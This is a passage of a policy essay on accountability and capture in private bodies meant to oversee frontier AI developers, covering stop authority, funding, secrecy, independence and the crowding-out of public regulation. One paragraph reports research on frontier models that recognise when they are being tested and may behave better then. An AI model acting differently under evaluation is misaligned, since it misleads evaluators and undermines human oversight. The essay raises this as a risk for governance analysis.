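| Body | Main forum | Must it explain itself? | Can the forum question and judge it? | Consequences | What can an exposed outsider do? |
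|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium (Frontier Model Forum) | Member companies | Probably, to members | Yes | Loss of fees or members | Seek publicity |
| Standards authority (as planned) | Founding companies | Not decided | Not decided | Founders could stop paying | Not decided |
| Licensed auditor (FRONTIER bill) | Commerce Department | Yes | Yes | Loss of licence | Sue, but only for wilful misconduct |
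| City coalition (GovAI Coalition) | Member agencies | Probably, to members | Yes | Members ignore it or leave | Vote, if they live in a member city |
| Staff association (recognised British union) | Union members | Yes, by law | Yes, including at elections | Leaders lose office | Seek publicity |

Only the auditor would answer mainly to a forum outside its own membership, and a statute would have to create that forum. The union meets Bovens's test most fully, because British law requires it to publish accounts and let members elect its leaders. But those members are well-paid engineers, some of whom own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. Elected governments back the city coalition, but its board members will serve as individuals, so voters could hardly blame their own city council for the board's decisions.

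### Recording who can stop a system

Developers could improve matters without waiting for these bodies. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that each developer publish who can stop a training run, a release or a running AI agent, and who can override that person. A useful disclosure would name someone, give the date the arrangement takes effect, include a number that others can check, and describe a stop that someone has used or tested. They would rather a company say it has never stopped anything than describe its procedures.

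Before acting on any consequential decision, the company would also record who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still reverse it. An outside supervisor would see the whole record, including objectors' names. The public would see a summary without those names, so that junior staff could object without being publicly identified. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after an objection the most informative figure. The number of decisions stopped is harder to interpret, because a high count might mean that supervisors are alert or that people earlier in the process are careless.

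Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that a record only makes a company answerable, and that accountability also requires someone who can impose a consequence after reading it. They want reviewers to judge how the company made the decision, not how it turned out, because people who expect punishment for bad luck will choose whatever is easiest to defend. A surgeon judged by death rate, for example, can keep it low by refusing the sickest patients.

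No frontier developer seems to have tried the full scheme. The paper supports it with fifty older practices, from football referees to the two-key rule for nuclear weapons. These illustrate the idea but don't show that it would work in an AI company. Three of its four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review. Still, the first step requires few resources and reveals little that would help a competitor. Consortia and standards bodies could keep the same record of their own decisions.

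### How a watchdog comes to serve its members

A body is captured when it comes to serve the industry it should restrain. Money, careers, secrecy and the need for information can each cause capture, even without bribery.

**Money.** A body that depends on a few companies for money will hesitate to offend them, but generous funding does not guarantee independence. Stanger gives the example of the Oversight Board, which Facebook, now Meta, set up in 2020 to rule on disputes over content and eventually funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. The board had no authority over that decision because the company had chosen what the board could review.

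Stanger thinks a standards body modelled on FINRA would have this flaw by design. That seems too strong for FINRA itself, since the Securities and Exchange Commission can rewrite FINRA's rules and overturn its decisions. The criticism fits the Standards Authority better, because its founders have gone ahead without a government supervisor.

Most people who can test a frontier model in depth have worked for a developer or might want to. An examiner who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to judge it leniently. Hiring academics only partly solves this problem. Stanger notes that leading universities increasingly rely on frontier developers for computing power and research credits, so a professor's laboratory may depend on the company the professor is judging.

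**Secrecy.** Secrecy can hide lenient decisions from outsiders, in public bodies as well as private ones. According to Stanger, in August 2026 US officials privately sent a few companies the framework for voluntary government review of new models, and will not publish it. The government also classifies the tests that decide which models the framework covers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials apply the framework equally to every developer.

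A body that relies on its members for information about their models may get less of it if it criticises them. Rost observes that developers can stop cooperating with Britain's AI Security Institute at any time, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when they refuse the institute access. Even access may not be enough. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised tests with nearly 80% accuracy, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test can mislead an honest evaluator even if its developer hides nothing.

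### What independence costs

A fixed levy would stop a developer from cutting an overseer's budget after a bad report. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that no contributor should provide more than 20% of the money. That cap would require at least five contributors, and the three founders of the Standards Authority could together supply at most 60%. But a fixed budget can't grow quickly when a new model needs unusually expensive tests.

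If outside directors held a majority, as FINRA's constitution requires, the members would not be able to outvote everyone else. Outsiders usually know less about the technology, so they decide more slowly and rely heavily on briefings from staff. Industry experts could sit with them and answer questions but not vote.

Cooling-off periods reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they also shrink a small pool of experts. If 60 of the 100 people qualified to test a model worked for a developer in the past year, a 12-month ban would leave only 40. Barring people only from judging their former employers would keep most of the experts available. They would still need to wait before joining a company they had examined, and the overseer might have to pay them during that time.

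Published decisions let outsiders compare how a body treats different companies. But they take time to edit, may show an attacker where a model is weak, and can make managers less frank with inspectors, which is why INPO keeps its grades confidential. A reasonable compromise is for the body to publish every decision with its main reasons, and to say when it has withheld something and for how long.

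Non-members also need a way to complain. The best precedent is probably the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which the Bank's board created in 1993. Two or more people who believe that a Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, can ask the panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own rules. The panel's first case concerned the planned Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. A standards body could likewise accept complaints from any country. Rivals might use complaints to delay a competitor's release, so the body would need staff to screen them, and most complaints should not suspend a release while the body investigates.

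Graduated sanctions, which begin with a warning and rise to suspension, let a body respond to a small breach without ruining the offender. But four steps of 14 days each would take 56 days, by which time a dangerous model might have millions of users. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore add a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. Companies must also believe that the body would use its strongest penalty. Switzerland's financial regulator had expressed concern about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the most severe, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

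Review by a public authority lets a company or a complainant challenge a private body's mistakes. It adds delay, which a deadline for each review would limit, and it exposes the body to shifts in government policy like those in Washington in 2026. Involving regulators from several countries would protect more of the people at risk, but it would also create what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, in which each forum judges the same conduct by different criteria.

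An expiry date forces someone to decide whether the body should still exist. But good staff may leave as the date approaches, and a developer under investigation may try to wait for the body to expire. The members should not control the renewal, because they could then close the body for doing its job. A legislature would be a better choice, if one is willing to take this on.

### Would private rules crowd out public ones?

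A private body with all these safeguards could still do harm if it persuaded legislators that they no longer needed to act. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this effect in experiments that described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This is a problem for frontier AI, because a voluntary body needs wide membership to prevent leakage. However, the experiments measured what people said they wanted, not which laws passed.

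Something similar may have happened in Washington in 2026, when the White House let the companies make the first move on standards. But Trump was already hostile to new rules, so the private plan may have been more an excuse for delay than the cause of it.

A safety standard can also displace law directly, as it would under Liccardo's bill to shield compliant developers from state liability.

Displacement isn't always bad. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett showed in 2000 that companies may improve their conduct just enough that campaigning for regulation is no longer worthwhile, and that under some conditions this leaves everyone better off. But in their model, companies have to satisfy the people who could campaign for a law. A patient in Kenya has almost no chance of securing an American law, so an American developer has little reason to offer that patient anything.

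The main reply to the objection is that private rules can prepare the way for public ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the New York Clearing House, an association of banks that opened in 1853. When rumours spread about a member, the association examined its books, published what it found, and could suspend or expel it. Legislation later took over much of this work. But Congress created the Federal Reserve only in 1913, after the panic of 1907 had spread through trust companies, most of which had stayed outside the clearing house's rules. The law came about partly because the private system did not cover these companies.

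In frontier AI, California made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers only two years after Anthropic voluntarily published its own. Legislators could see what a framework looked like and knew that companies could produce one.

A private body's founding terms can make this outcome more likely. They could require the body to share its test methods and incident data with legislators, and forbid it to lobby against binding rules or offer its members protection from lawsuits. They could also set the body to expire early if a public regulator took over its work. The Standards Authority has no published charter yet, so its founders could still include all of these terms.
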